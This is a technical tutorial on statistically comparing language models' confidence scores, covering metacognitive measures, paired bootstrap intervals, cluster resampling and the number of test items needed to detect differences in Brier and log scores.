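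Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, used the M-ratio on open-ended questions and later abandoned it. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions in two versions, one of which stored the model's numbers less precisely. The M-ratio for arts and literature was 0.61 in the less precise version, the lowest of four subjects, and 1.54 in the other, the highest. The AUROC put the subjects in the same order both times. (Cacioli gives the rank correlation between the two sets of M-ratios as 0.00, but the published ratios give −0.2.)

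Chance may explain much of this reshuffling. All the d′ values were below 0.9, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies errors. Cacioli also retrained two copies of the model, one on science questions and the other on questions from all four subjects. On 616 science test questions, the copies' meta-d′ values differed by only 0.04, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.46 to 0.42. That interval is wider than either meta-d′ value, since both were below 0.6.

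In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), Cacioli gives a stronger reason to drop the ratio of meta-d′ to d′. In a two-choice task, d′ comes from the answers and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. Open-ended questions offer no such choice. If evaluators use "right" and "wrong" as the categories instead, both numbers come from the same table of confidence against correctness. The ratio should then be close to 1 unless the spread of confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Ratios from 0.47 to 1.54, like those in the earlier experiment, would reflect violated assumptions and noise rather than self-knowledge.

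### Normalised metacognitive information

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*. It is the share of the entropy of correctness that the confidence explains:

[H(a) − Σ w_k H(a_k)] / H(a).

For a calibrated model, the information equals the log skill score, so A scores 0.305 and B scores 0. The two measures differ when a model is miscalibrated. If A overstates its confidence, its log skill falls to 0.228 but its information stays at 0.305, because the information measure uses the stated confidence values only to group answers.

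The measure treats confidence values only as labels, so it also ignores their order. A model that stated 0.2 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one would score a perfect 1, but its AUROC would be 0. Small samples inflate the estimate, as they do for resolution. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidences 2,000 times and subtracting the information that appears by chance.

Dividing by H(a) adjusts for the share of right answers but not for how hard the mistakes are to spot. For the model that improved on the hard half of its items, normalised information falls from 0.71 to 0.18. Dayan's other version divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. This would adjust for difficulty, but d′ is not defined for open-ended questions.

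### A result that changed with the grading

Cacioli applied the measure to four open models: Llama-3-8B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The models answered factual questions from two datasets, 5,000 from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in the answer.

The first version of the paper used the M-ratio. When Cacioli switched to normalised information, the direction of the difference between models reversed. On TriviaQA, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence appeared to be:

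| Model | Accuracy | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.328 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 42.8% | 0.292 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.276 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.143 |

The rank correlation was −1.00. Cacioli reported the same order on Natural Questions, but the two Llama models are swapped in the published figures for that dataset.

Cacioli then found an error in the grading. The program accepted an answer only if it matched a reference answer exactly or was at least 85% similar to it in its characters, so it often rejected longer replies that contained the right answer. This penalised the wordiest model most. After Cacioli corrected the grading, the rank correlation between accuracy and information was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim of an inverse link. With only four models, a third of random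 orderings would give a correlation of 0.80 or stronger, positive or negative.

The correction changed Mistral's figures most. In all four subjects that the uncorrected version covered, its confidence had been the most informative of the four models'. After the correction, it ranked third in three subjects and second in the other. Bad grading can inflate this kind of measure if the grader wrongly rejects longer replies and those replies also have lower average word probabilities, because confidence then predicts which replies the grader will reject.

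The corrected order is also provisional. In a further check of 630 replies from seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected were right, and this error rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4. After the correction, Gemma's confidence was the least informative on both datasets. Normalised information, the more elaborate measure, ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC on both datasets.

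### What these measures say about "better confidence"

The AUROC and normalised information measure discrimination, the third of the three meanings of "better confidence". They don't show whether answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, or which model has the lowest overall loss. The M-ratio measures something narrower, the share of the available evidence that the confidence scores reflect, and it has a clear meaning only for two-way choices.

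A user comparing models on discrimination also needs to know their accuracy. Cacioli calculated how accurate each model would be if a system accepted only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. On the corrected grades, Gemma's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 80.1% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 58.4% to 82.8%, so the model with lower overall accuracy became the better choice. The base version of Llama gained the most of these three, 26 points, but reached only 74.0%.

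## Paired bootstrap intervals for a difference in score

Model A's Brier score of 0.15 and model B's 0.09 are long-run averages. On a test of 200 items, chance could easily move either score by 0.03. A comparison therefore needs an interval that shows how much the difference between the scores might change with other questions of the same kind. The *paired bootstrap* estimates this by resampling the items many times and recomputing the difference each time.

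### Why shared items call for pairing

Let D be A's penalty on an item minus B's penalty on the same item, so that a positive D means A did worse. Its variance is

Var(D) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to incur large penalties on the same items. Hard questions then raise both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect. Computing a separate error bar for each model and combining them ignores the covariance, which usually makes the interval too wide.

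A's Brier penalty has four possible values: 0.01 on 45% of items, 0.81 on 5%, 0.49 on 15% and 0.09 on 35%. Their variance is 0.0492. B's penalty is 0.01 on 90% of items and 0.81 on 10%, with a variance of 0.0576. The standard deviation of D then depends on how the penalties are related:

| Correlation between the penalties | Standard deviation of D | Standard error, 200 items | Approximate 95% interval around 0.06 |
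|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.023 | 0.015 to 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.016 | 0.028 to 0.092 |

The variance at a correlation of 0.5 is half as large, so pairing helps as much as doubling the number of items.

A correlation that high isn't guaranteed, even if the models fail on the same questions. Suppose the questions B gets wrong are a random subset of those A gets wrong. A's average penalty on its wrong answers is 0.18, barely above its overall average of 0.15, and the correlation is only 0.05. For a correlation of 0.5, B's mistakes would have to fall on questions where A's average penalty is about 0.48. The correlation depends on whether the models have large penalties on the same questions, which an evaluator can only find out from the data.

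Score differences also vary more when models rate their own answers than when they forecast the same events. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.8 for one event give a Brier difference of −0.03 if it happens and 0.17 if it doesn't. The large-sample theory of Lai and colleagues gives the variance from such an event as 4(q₁ − q₂)²p(1 − p), where q₁ and q₂ are the forecasts and p is the true chance. This variance is zero when the forecasts agree, but the Brier scores of two models that both state 0.9 for their own answers differ by 0.80 whenever only one of them is right.

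If the interval for A's loss minus B's lies entirely above zero, B very probably has the lower loss on questions like these. B's higher accuracy could still be the whole reason, because the interval doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the confidence scores.

### The algorithm on six items

To compute the interval:

1. Compute both models' penalties on each of the n items and subtract to get D. The mean of D is the estimate.
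2. Draw n items at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some items will appear more than once and others not at all. Keep both models' results on an item together.
3. Compute the mean of D over the drawn items.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Sort the 10,000 means. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of a 95% interval.

The table shows six items with confidence values that A and B might give.

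| Item | A's confidence | A's answer | A's penalty | B's confidence | B's answer | B's penalty | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.3 | right | 0.49 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.48 |
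| 6 | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | −0.72 |

The values of D add up to 0.64, so the estimate is 0.64/6 = 0.107, with B ahead.

Suppose the first resample draws items 3, 1, 6, 2, 6 and 4, so item 5 is missing and item 6 appears twice. The sum is 0.80 + 0 − 0.72 + 0 − 0.72 + 0.08 = −0.56, so the mean is −0.093 and A is ahead. Replacing item 5 with a second copy of item 6 moved the mean by a fifth of the whole Brier scale, so six items are too few for comparing models.

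### Measures that need recomputing

A skill score's reference score depends on all the outcomes together, so the skill score is not an average over items. The evaluator therefore has to recompute each model's accuracy and reference score in every resample.

In the resample above, A is right on two of the six draws and B on four. Both reference scores are therefore 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. A's Brier score is 0.183 and B's is 0.277, so their skills are 0.175 and −0.245, a gap of 0.42. If the evaluator kept the reference scores from the original six items, 0.25 for A and 0.139 for B, the gap would be 1.26. The original reference scores don't account for the constant forecast also doing worse when a resample contains more of B's mistakes.

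If the evaluator fixed the reference in advance, it should stay fixed across resamples. If the reference is an accuracy estimated from separate held-out items, that estimate is uncertain too, so the evaluator can redraw the held-out items along with the test items.

The AUROC and the difference a(1 − a) − Brier need the same treatment, as do ECE and the estimates of reliability and resolution. Chance differences within bins already inflate the original estimates of these last three, and resampling the items adds more. Their resampled values therefore tend to lie above the original estimates, so a percentile interval can be off-centre.

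### Redrawing whole questions

The bootstrap treats each redrawn unit as independent. If a model answers the same question five times, the five answers aren't independent, and redrawing them one at a time makes the interval too narrow. Redrawing questions, and keeping all the answers to each one, fixes this. When items share a source, as SQuAD questions about the same passage do, the unit to redraw is the whole passage.

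Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, follows this rule when testing whether a model's behaviour changes after further training. Two of the test sets each contain 30 questions with six paraphrases per question, and Kaplan redraws the questions. If the measured differences for any two paraphrases of a question had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean would be 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times what 180 independent items would give, so the 180 paraphrases in each set would be worth about 51 independent items.

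*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole clusters in this way. It cites work by Evan Miller in which the correct standard errors were more than three times the naive ones. Whether a sample is small also depends on the number of clusters, so a test with 30 questions has the problems of a 30-item test, however many times the model answers each question.

### Three ways to turn resamples into an interval

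The interval in step 5 is the *percentile* interval. It is too narrow in small samples because the spread of the resampled means is only √((n − 1)/n) times as large as it should be, and the percentiles don't account for the error in estimating that spread. For bell-shaped differences, the percentile interval is narrower than the standard t interval by about 30% with six items, 12% with 15 and 2% with 100.

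The *BCa* interval ("bias-corrected and accelerated") uses the same sorted means but changes which percentiles it reads off. In place of the levels 2.5% and 97.5% it uses

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − k(z₀ + z))),

with z = −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. The bias correction z₀ is the point with the same share below it as the share of resampled means that fall below the original estimate. The acceleration k allows for the spread changing with the true value. For a plain mean, k is the skewness of D (a measure of how lopsided its distribution is) divided by 6√n. With 50 items and a skewness of 2, k and z₀ are both about 0.047, and the BCa interval runs from the 4.4th percentile to the 98.8th. This moves the interval towards the long tail.

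The *studentized* interval, or bootstrap-t, computes a ratio in each resample: the resampled mean minus the original mean, divided by the resample's own standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of this ratio, q_low and q_high, replace the values in a t table. The interval runs from

mean − q_high × standard error to mean − q_low × standard error,

where the mean and standard error come from the original data. It allows for skewness and for uncertainty about the spread. For a skill score, however, each resample needs a standard error of its own, which usually means running a second bootstrap inside the first.

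Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested these intervals for a statistics package called evalstats. The simulations drew paired scores for two models from many distributions and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true difference. This share, the *coverage*, should be 95%. For continuous scores between 0 and 1, average coverage was:

| Interval | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 80 items | 100 items |
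|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| BCa | 91.1% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Studentized | 94.2% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| t interval | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The percentile interval's shortfall in coverage at 15 items is about what we would expect from its narrowness, since theory gives 92.1% coverage for bell-shaped data. BCa did slightly worse, probably because 15 items are too few to estimate skewness well. Coverage in some settings was well below average. In its worst setting, BCa covered the true difference only 78.7% of the time, and the t interval 86.7%.

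The bootstrap did much worse on right-or-wrong scores. The percentile interval's coverage was 62.9% at 15 items and 88.6% at 100, and BCa and the studentized interval had lower coverage at each size. One of Arawjo's settings shows why. Model Y passes and model X fails on 8% of all items, and the two agree on the rest. A sample of 15 items has a 29% chance of containing no disagreements, in which case every resample gives a difference of zero and the interval runs from zero to zero. The suite deliberately includes several such extreme settings. The percentile interval did better on samples from real right-or-wrong benchmark results, where its coverage rose from 83.0% to 95.5%.

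Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. The simulations didn't include Brier or log scores, and it isn't clear which of the two sets of results applies to them. A Brier difference can take many values, but it may be close to zero on most items. If A's and B's penalties are unrelated, D is between 0 and 0.08 on 72% of items, and the result depends on the other 28%. I expect coverage to fall between the two sets of figures, and closer to the right-or-wrong figures when both models are very accurate.

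### Few mistakes and extreme mistakes

The bootstrap can only redraw items that are in the sample. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 0.99 has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 items. When that happens, its penalty is 0.0001 on every item, and the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width at 0.0001, although the model's long-run score is 0.0099.

The same problem occurs in a milder form when the model makes only a few mistakes. If the test contains one wrong answer, about 37% of resamples contain none. This falls to 13% with two wrong answers, 5% with three and 2% with four. In resamples without mistakes, accuracy is 1, so the skill score and AUROC are undefined. Dropping these resamples without comment removes the ones in which the model was most accurate. The evaluator should report how many there were, or use the difference a(1 − a) − Brier, which is always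 defined.

A single confident error can determine the whole interval for a difference in log score. Suppose two models have the same penalty on each of 199 items, and both are wrong on the 200th, where the first model stated a confidence of 1.00 and the second 0.50. With confidences clipped at ε = 0.001, their penalties on that item are 6.91 and 0.69 nats, so the mean difference is 6.21/200 = 0.031. Each time the item is drawn in a resample, it adds 0.031 to that resample's mean difference. The item is absent from 37% of resamples and appears three times or fewer in 98%, so the percentile interval runs from 0 to 0.093. With ε = 0.000001, the upper end would be 0.197.

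Neither BCa nor the studentized interval can fix this, because one observation is almost no evidence of how often such errors happen. It helps to report the number of wrong answers behind each interval and to recompute the log difference without its most extreme item. If the ranking changes, the test doesn't support a conclusion about log scores.

### The paired t interval

The usual alternative takes the mean of D plus or minus about two standard errors:

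mean(D) ± t × SD(D)/√n,

where t is 1.97 for 200 items and 2.57 for six. The matching paired t-test asks whether this interval would include zero. For the six items above, SD(D) is 0.515 and the interval runs from −0.43 to 0.65.

The t interval assumes that the mean of D has a roughly bell-shaped distribution across samples. The differences themselves need not be bell-shaped, and the approximation improves as items are added. Arawjo's results for continuous scores suggest that the t interval is at least as good as the percentile bootstrap for a mean difference, and it needs no resampling. It has the same weakness as the bootstrap when mistakes are rare, because a sample without errors has no spread. The bootstrap is more useful for skill scores, the AUROC and other measures that have no simple standard error.

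Chandrahas also offers a *sign-flip test*. If the two models were interchangeable on every item, each D would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test flips the signs of the differences at random and counts how often their total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. For the six items, 10 of the 16 ways of assigning signs to the four nonzero differences give a total at least that far from zero, so p = 0.63.

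### Two published uses

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of the open model GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each rewarded with a different proper scoring rule. They tested every version on 965 questions, with five forecasts per question. The bootstrap resampled the questions 2,000 times, keeping each version's five forecasts for a question together.

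The version trained with the log score had a Brier score of 0.1653, against 0.1861 for the untrained model. The difference was −0.0207, with a 95% interval from −0.0304 to −0.0116. Both versions forecast the same events, so the uncertainty term cancels and the difference is a fair measure of forecasting. The interval's width implies that the per-question differences have a standard deviation of about 0.15, well below the 0.23 to 0.33 for A and B.

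Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had a less clear result in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They compared five ways of organising several calls to Claude Opus 4.6 into one forecast, using markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. All five arrangements gave a usable forecast for 94 markets. The arrangement in which agents converge on a consensus had the worst Brier score. The 95% percentile bootstrap intervals for the difference between its score and those of three other arrangements, each based on 10,000 resamples, excluded zero, but paired t-tests on the same three differences gave p-values from 0.075 to 0.082.

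Their explanation is that the differences have lopsided tails, which are heavy because some markets resolved against a very confident forecast. The t-test treats the differences as roughly normal, whereas the percentile interval follows their lopsided shape, which here moves the endpoint nearest zero closer to the estimate. They call the intervals exploratory, and none of the three results remains significant after correcting for the ten comparisons they made.

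The explanation is plausible. With 94 markets, the percentile interval is generally only 2% too narrow, which is too little to explain the disagreement. There is also a theoretical reason to move the end nearer zero inwards when the long tail points away from zero, and a studentized interval would move it further than the percentile interval does. But a few badly missed markets may be causing the lopsidedness, and a new set of markets might not have it. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because between 2.0% and 2.4% of the resampled differences fell on the other side of zero, which corresponds to two-sided p-values of about 0.04 to 0.05.

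### What the interval leaves out

The interval describes what would happen with other questions of the same kind, while everything else stayed the same.

Grading errors recur in every resample. If a grader marks a correct answer wrong when its confidence was 0.9, the Brier penalty rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Making this error on 5% of B's correct answers would add 0.036 to B's score, which is more than half of its lead over A. The interval would then be centred on the wrong value, and adding more items would only narrow it around that value.

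This can happen even when a program agrees closely with human graders. Arawjo found that uncorrected tests still produced too many false positives when language models graded the answers. Better agreement reduced the problem for right-or-wrong grades but didn't remove it. evalstats corrects for it with *prediction-powered inference*, in which people grade a random subset of the items. In its simplest form, the method computes the difference from the program's grades on all items, then adds the average error found in the subset. The interval includes the uncertainty of that correction.

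The interval also applies only to the prompt used. If asking for confidence differently would lower A's stated confidence by ten points and leave B's unchanged, resampling the questions will not reveal it. The evaluator has to run the test with several prompts to see whether the ranking holds.

The interval includes part of the variation between runs. When a model gives each answer independently with some randomness, that randomness is already in the spread of D, even if each question has only one answer. The interval misses variation in training and anything that shifts a whole run, such as an update to the model under the same name. Turtel and colleagues repeated the training with the log and Brier rewards three times each. The log-trained versions' Brier scores ranged from 0.1638 to 0.1670 and the Brier-trained versions' from 0.1635 to 0.1682. This variation is small beside the gap of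 0.02 to the untrained model, but large enough to reverse the order of the two rewards. The Brier-trained version was slightly ahead in the main comparison but behind on the average of the three repeats.

The difference in score also depends on how the evaluator combines repeated answers. Scoring the median of the five forecasts for each question reduced the log-trained version's lead from 0.021 to 0.016.

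### The correction for repeated answers

Repeated answers also let researchers compare a model's confidence with its chance of answering the question correctly over many attempts. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proposed ACE, make this comparison in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* and call it *capability calibration*.

Let μ be the model's long-run share of right answers to one question, and let s be its confidence for that question. As before, the expected Brier penalty on a single answer is (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ). Averaging over questions gives their correction:

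mean of (s − μ)² = expected Brier score − mean of μ(1 − μ).

The subtracted term is the chance variation in individual answers. It is at most a(1 − a), so its upper limit depends on accuracy, and the term usually differs between models.

Suppose A's chance of being right is 0.9 on every question where it states 0.9, and 0.3 on every question where it states 0.3. Its correction is 0.15, which lowers its score from 0.15 to 0. If B has a 0.9 chance on every question, its correction is 0.09, which also lowers its score to 0. B's lead of 0.06 disappears because both models state their exact chances. But if B always gets the same 90% of questions right and the same 10% wrong, each μ is 1 or 0. B's correction is then zero and its score stays at 0.09, so A is ahead. A test with one answer per question can't distinguish these two versions of B.

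Published results suggest that the correction varies considerably between models. Yang, Wu and colleagues compared the correctness of one answer with the model's long-run accuracy on each question of a 500-question mathematics test. The mean squared gap, which estimates the correction, was 0.024 for gpt-oss-20b, 0.035 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and 0.054 for Qwen3-8B. Applying the correction would therefore change the difference in score between gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B by 0.03, more than the whole effect of training in the forecasting study.

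Replacing μ with μ̂, the share of right answers in m attempts, removes only part of the effect of luck. The remainder is 1/m of the full correction, or 0.030 for A and 0.018 for B with five attempts in the first case above. Subtracting μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(m − 1) from each squared gap removes this remainder on average. In a bootstrap, the evaluator redraws whole questions with all their attempts and repeats this calculation in each resample.

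The formula applies only when the model's confidence on a question is the same whichever answer it gives. A model that rates each answer separately may give lower confidence to its wrong answers. Its Brier score can then be lower than the mean of μ(1 − μ), and the subtraction would give a negative number for what is meant to be a squared error.

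## How many items a comparison needs

With 200 items and unrelated penalties, the interval for A's Brier score minus B's runs from 0.015 to 0.105 if the estimate equals the true difference of 0.06. A different set of 200 items could easily give an estimate of 0.04, and the interval would then include zero. An evaluator therefore needs to know, before running a test, how often a sample of a given size would detect a real difference.

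### From the spread of D to the number of items

*Power* is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Here "detecting" means that the 95% interval for the mean of D excludes zero, which happens when the mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed mean falls short half the time, so power is only 50%. For 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The standard error is SD(D)/√N, so

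δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × SD(D)/√N,

and solving for N gives

N = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD(D) / δ)².

The table gives the number of items for Brier differences, rounded up.

| Difference to detect | SD of D = 0.1 | SD of D = 0.2 | SD of D = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 785 | 3,140 | 7,064 |
| 0.02 | 197 | 785 | 1,766 |
| 0.05 | 32 | 126 | 283 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of items needed. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 in the formula, which raises every figure by about a third. The smallest figures are rough because the bell-curve approximation is poor with so few items.

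If the number of items is fixed, the first formula gives the *smallest detectable difference*, 2.80 × SD(D)/√N. The name is a little misleading, because a test can also detect smaller differences, but less often.

The smallest detectable difference is larger than the half-width of the 95% confidence interval, though the two are easy to confuse. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared ways of making small models reason better, using 150 questions per setting. The typical standard error of a difference in accuracy was 2.6 percentage points, and Mirzaei concludes that the design can identify differences of roughly five to six points. The half-width is 1.96 × 2.6 = 5.1 points, but the design would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. At 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is 7.3 points.

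### Models A and B

If the penalties for A and B are uncorrelated, the variance of D is 0.0492 + 0.0576 = 0.1068, and an evaluator needs 233 items to detect their difference of 0.06 with 80% power. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance is 0.0536 and the evaluator needs 117 items. With 200 items, power is 74% if the penalties are uncorrelated and 96% if the correlation is 0.5.

This comparison needs more items with the log score. If the penalties are unrelated, the variance of D is 0.748, and detecting the difference of 0.143 nats takes 288 items.

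An evaluator can estimate the standard deviation of D by running both models on a small pilot set, computing D for each item, and taking the standard deviation of those values. The pilot shouldn't be too small. The six items in the earlier bootstrap example had a standard deviation of 0.515, and by that estimate the comparison would need about 580 items.

Even with 50 items, the estimate of B's variance depends heavily on chance, because B's few mistakes account for most of that variance. B would make five mistakes on average, but there is an 11% chance of two or fewer and a 12% chance of eight or more. An evaluator who measured A's variance correctly and assumed that the two models' penalties were unrelated would calculate that the comparison needs 161 items if B made two mistakes and 295 if it made eight. Planning for the upper end of such a range is sensible.

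The pilot is a bad source for δ because, with 50 items, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.046, nearly as large as the difference itself.

### When repeated answers help

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave an earlier version of the formula that also covers repeated answers. It splits the variance of D into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in each model's answers. If each model answers every question K times and the evaluator averages the scores, the formula is

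N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' average scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of each model's scores across repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions.

In Miller's example, each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.5, and repeated answers don't vary. Miller calculates that detecting a difference of 0.03 takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000. Miller sets ω² to 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727. The advice is still reasonable, because an evaluator can't count on a correlation of 0.5.

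Whether repeating questions helps to compare A and B depends on why their answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose each answer is an independent draw that is correct with exactly the probability the model states. A's expected penalty is 0.09 on the questions where it states 0.9 and 0.21 where it states 0.3, so ω² is 0.06² = 0.0036. The rest of the variance comes from randomness in the answers. With five answers per question, the total variance falls from 0.1068 to 0.0242, and 53 questions are enough. If both models give the same answer every time, repeats add nothing and the comparison still needs 233 questions.

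### Why accurate models need larger tests

A model with 95% accuracy gets about ten of 200 items wrong, but the number could easily be 4 or 16 by chance. The skill score's denominator, the uncertainty term a(1 − a), would be 0.020 with 4 wrong answers and 0.074 with 16.

The few errors also determine reliability and resolution. Suppose a model states 0.99 confidence on 100 items and gets one wrong, then states 0.91 on another 100 and gets nine wrong. Its resolution is 0.04² = 0.0016, its reliability error is 0, and its skill is 0.034. If one of the nine errors had fallen in the 0.99 group instead, accuracy would be 0.98 in that group and 0.92 in the other. Resolution would drop to 0.0009, reliability error would rise to 0.0001, and skill would halve to 0.017.

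Raw scores have a related problem, because differences between accurate models are small but a single mistake still adds a large penalty. Suppose two models are 80% accurate, state a confidence of about 0.8 on every item and make their mistakes independently. Their Brier scores are about 0.16, and the standard deviation of D is 0.34. Detecting a 10% difference in score takes about 3,500 items. If both models are 95% accurate and state about 0.95, the standard deviation falls only to 0.28, but a 10% difference is now 0.00475. Detecting it takes about 26,800 items.

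Weather forecasters have this problem with rare events, and mistakes are rare events for a model that is nearly always right. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino found in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that when an event is infrequent, it takes a few hundred forecasts to establish that a forecaster has skill.

### Differences in skill

A skill score isn't an average over items, so the formula for N doesn't apply to it directly. The *delta method* gets round this by approximating the skill score with an average. It works out how much each item moves the score, to a first approximation. For an item with penalty x and correctness z, answered by a model with accuracy a and Brier score S, that amount is proportional to

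−(x − S)/u + S(1 − 2a)(z − a)/u², where u = a(1 − a).

The first part is the effect on the Brier score, and the second is the effect on the reference score. The standard deviation of the difference between two models' values then replaces SD(D). Siegert uses the same kind of approximation for the sampling variances of reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

For example, suppose two calibrated models make their mistakes independently. The first is right on 80% of items and states a confidence of 0.9 on half of all items and 0.7 on the other half. The second is right on 95% and states 0.99 on half and 0.91 on the other half.

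| Measure | 80% accurate | 95% accurate | Difference | SD per item | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.046 | 0.104 | 0.288 | 60 |
| a(1 − a) − Brier | 0.010 | 0.0016 | 0.0084 | 0.079 | 700 |
| Brier skill | 0.0625 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.529 | 2,650 |

Sixty items are enough to show that the more accurate model has the lower Brier score, but showing that the less accurate model has the higher skill takes more than 2,400. Most of the raw difference comes from accuracy, and the remainder after adjusting for accuracy is small and noisy. Testing the difference a(1 − a) − Brier takes far fewer items than testing the ratio, which is another reason to prefer the difference for testing.

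Comparing skill can also require fewer items than comparing raw scores. For A and B, the skill difference is 0.375, and the same calculation gives about 50 items, compared with 233 for the raw scores. An evaluator should therefore do the calculation separately for each measure.

### What accuracy leaderboards can resolve

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) applied the formula to two public leaderboards. The study concerns accuracy, so D is the difference between two right-or-wrong scores. For each pair of models, Kotawala put the observed gap into the formula and called the pair unresolved if the leaderboard had fewer questions than the formula required.

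The first leaderboard gave 40 comparisons, from five open models on four tests, and 11 were unresolved. They included all seven comparisons with gaps of up to two percentage points and four of the ten with gaps between two and five points. All comparisons with larger gaps were resolved.

The second comparison covered the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking were unresolved, rising to six when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that would take only 433 independent questions to resolve, but it varied so much by subject that clustering raised the requirement to 13,621. The clustered figure matters to someone who wants to know whether the gap would hold in other subjects, but not to someone who cares only about these 14. The number of unresolved pairs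 also depends on how the evaluator defines clusters, and ranged from five to nine under the other definitions Kotawala tried, apart from random groups.

When the observed gap goes into the formula, a pair is resolved only if the gap is at least 2.80 standard errors. Significance requires only 1.96, so a pair can be significant but unresolved. One of the four unresolved MMLU-Pro pairs, for example, has a p-value of 0.007. Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single pair, the ratio of actual to required items carries no more information than the p-value, and warns against using power at the observed gap to argue that a ranking is true or false. I would use the interval to judge a test that has already been run, and save this calculation for planning the next one.

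On the 40 comparisons of the first leaderboard, an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as one that pairs the questions. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired, because it subtracts the covariance.

Kotawala also describes a shortcut that can roughly halve the true requirement. An evaluator takes a sample size from a calculator for two separate groups and multiplies it by 1 minus the correlation. The result is too small if the calculator's figure includes the variance of only one model's score, because the variance of D depends on both. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut reduces 736 items to 515, but the comparison needs 1,028. Calculators follow different conventions, so it helps to test the calculator on this example first. The shortcut will work if the calculator gives 1,471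 but not if it gives 736. The same mistake with Brier scores, using only B's variance and a correlation of 0.5, would give 63 items for A and B instead of the required 117.

### Foresight Arena's 350 predictions

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) describe a benchmark in which AI agents forecast events on Polymarket and each agent's Brier score is compared with that of the market price. They estimate that detecting a Brier score advantage of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved predictions.

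The estimate assumes 80% power, independent markets, events with a true chance of 50%, and forecasts that differ from the market price by 0.15. Under these assumptions the standard deviation of D is 0.15. It also assumes a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for an advantage and replaces 1.96 with 1.645:

N = ((1.645 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 348.

The two-sided test used for A and B would need 442 items. The number would also be much larger for models that rate their own answers, because two models can state the same confidence and still get very different penalties. With the variances of A and B, detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 1,050 items if the two models' penalties had a correlation of 0.5, and about 2,100 if they were uncorrelated.

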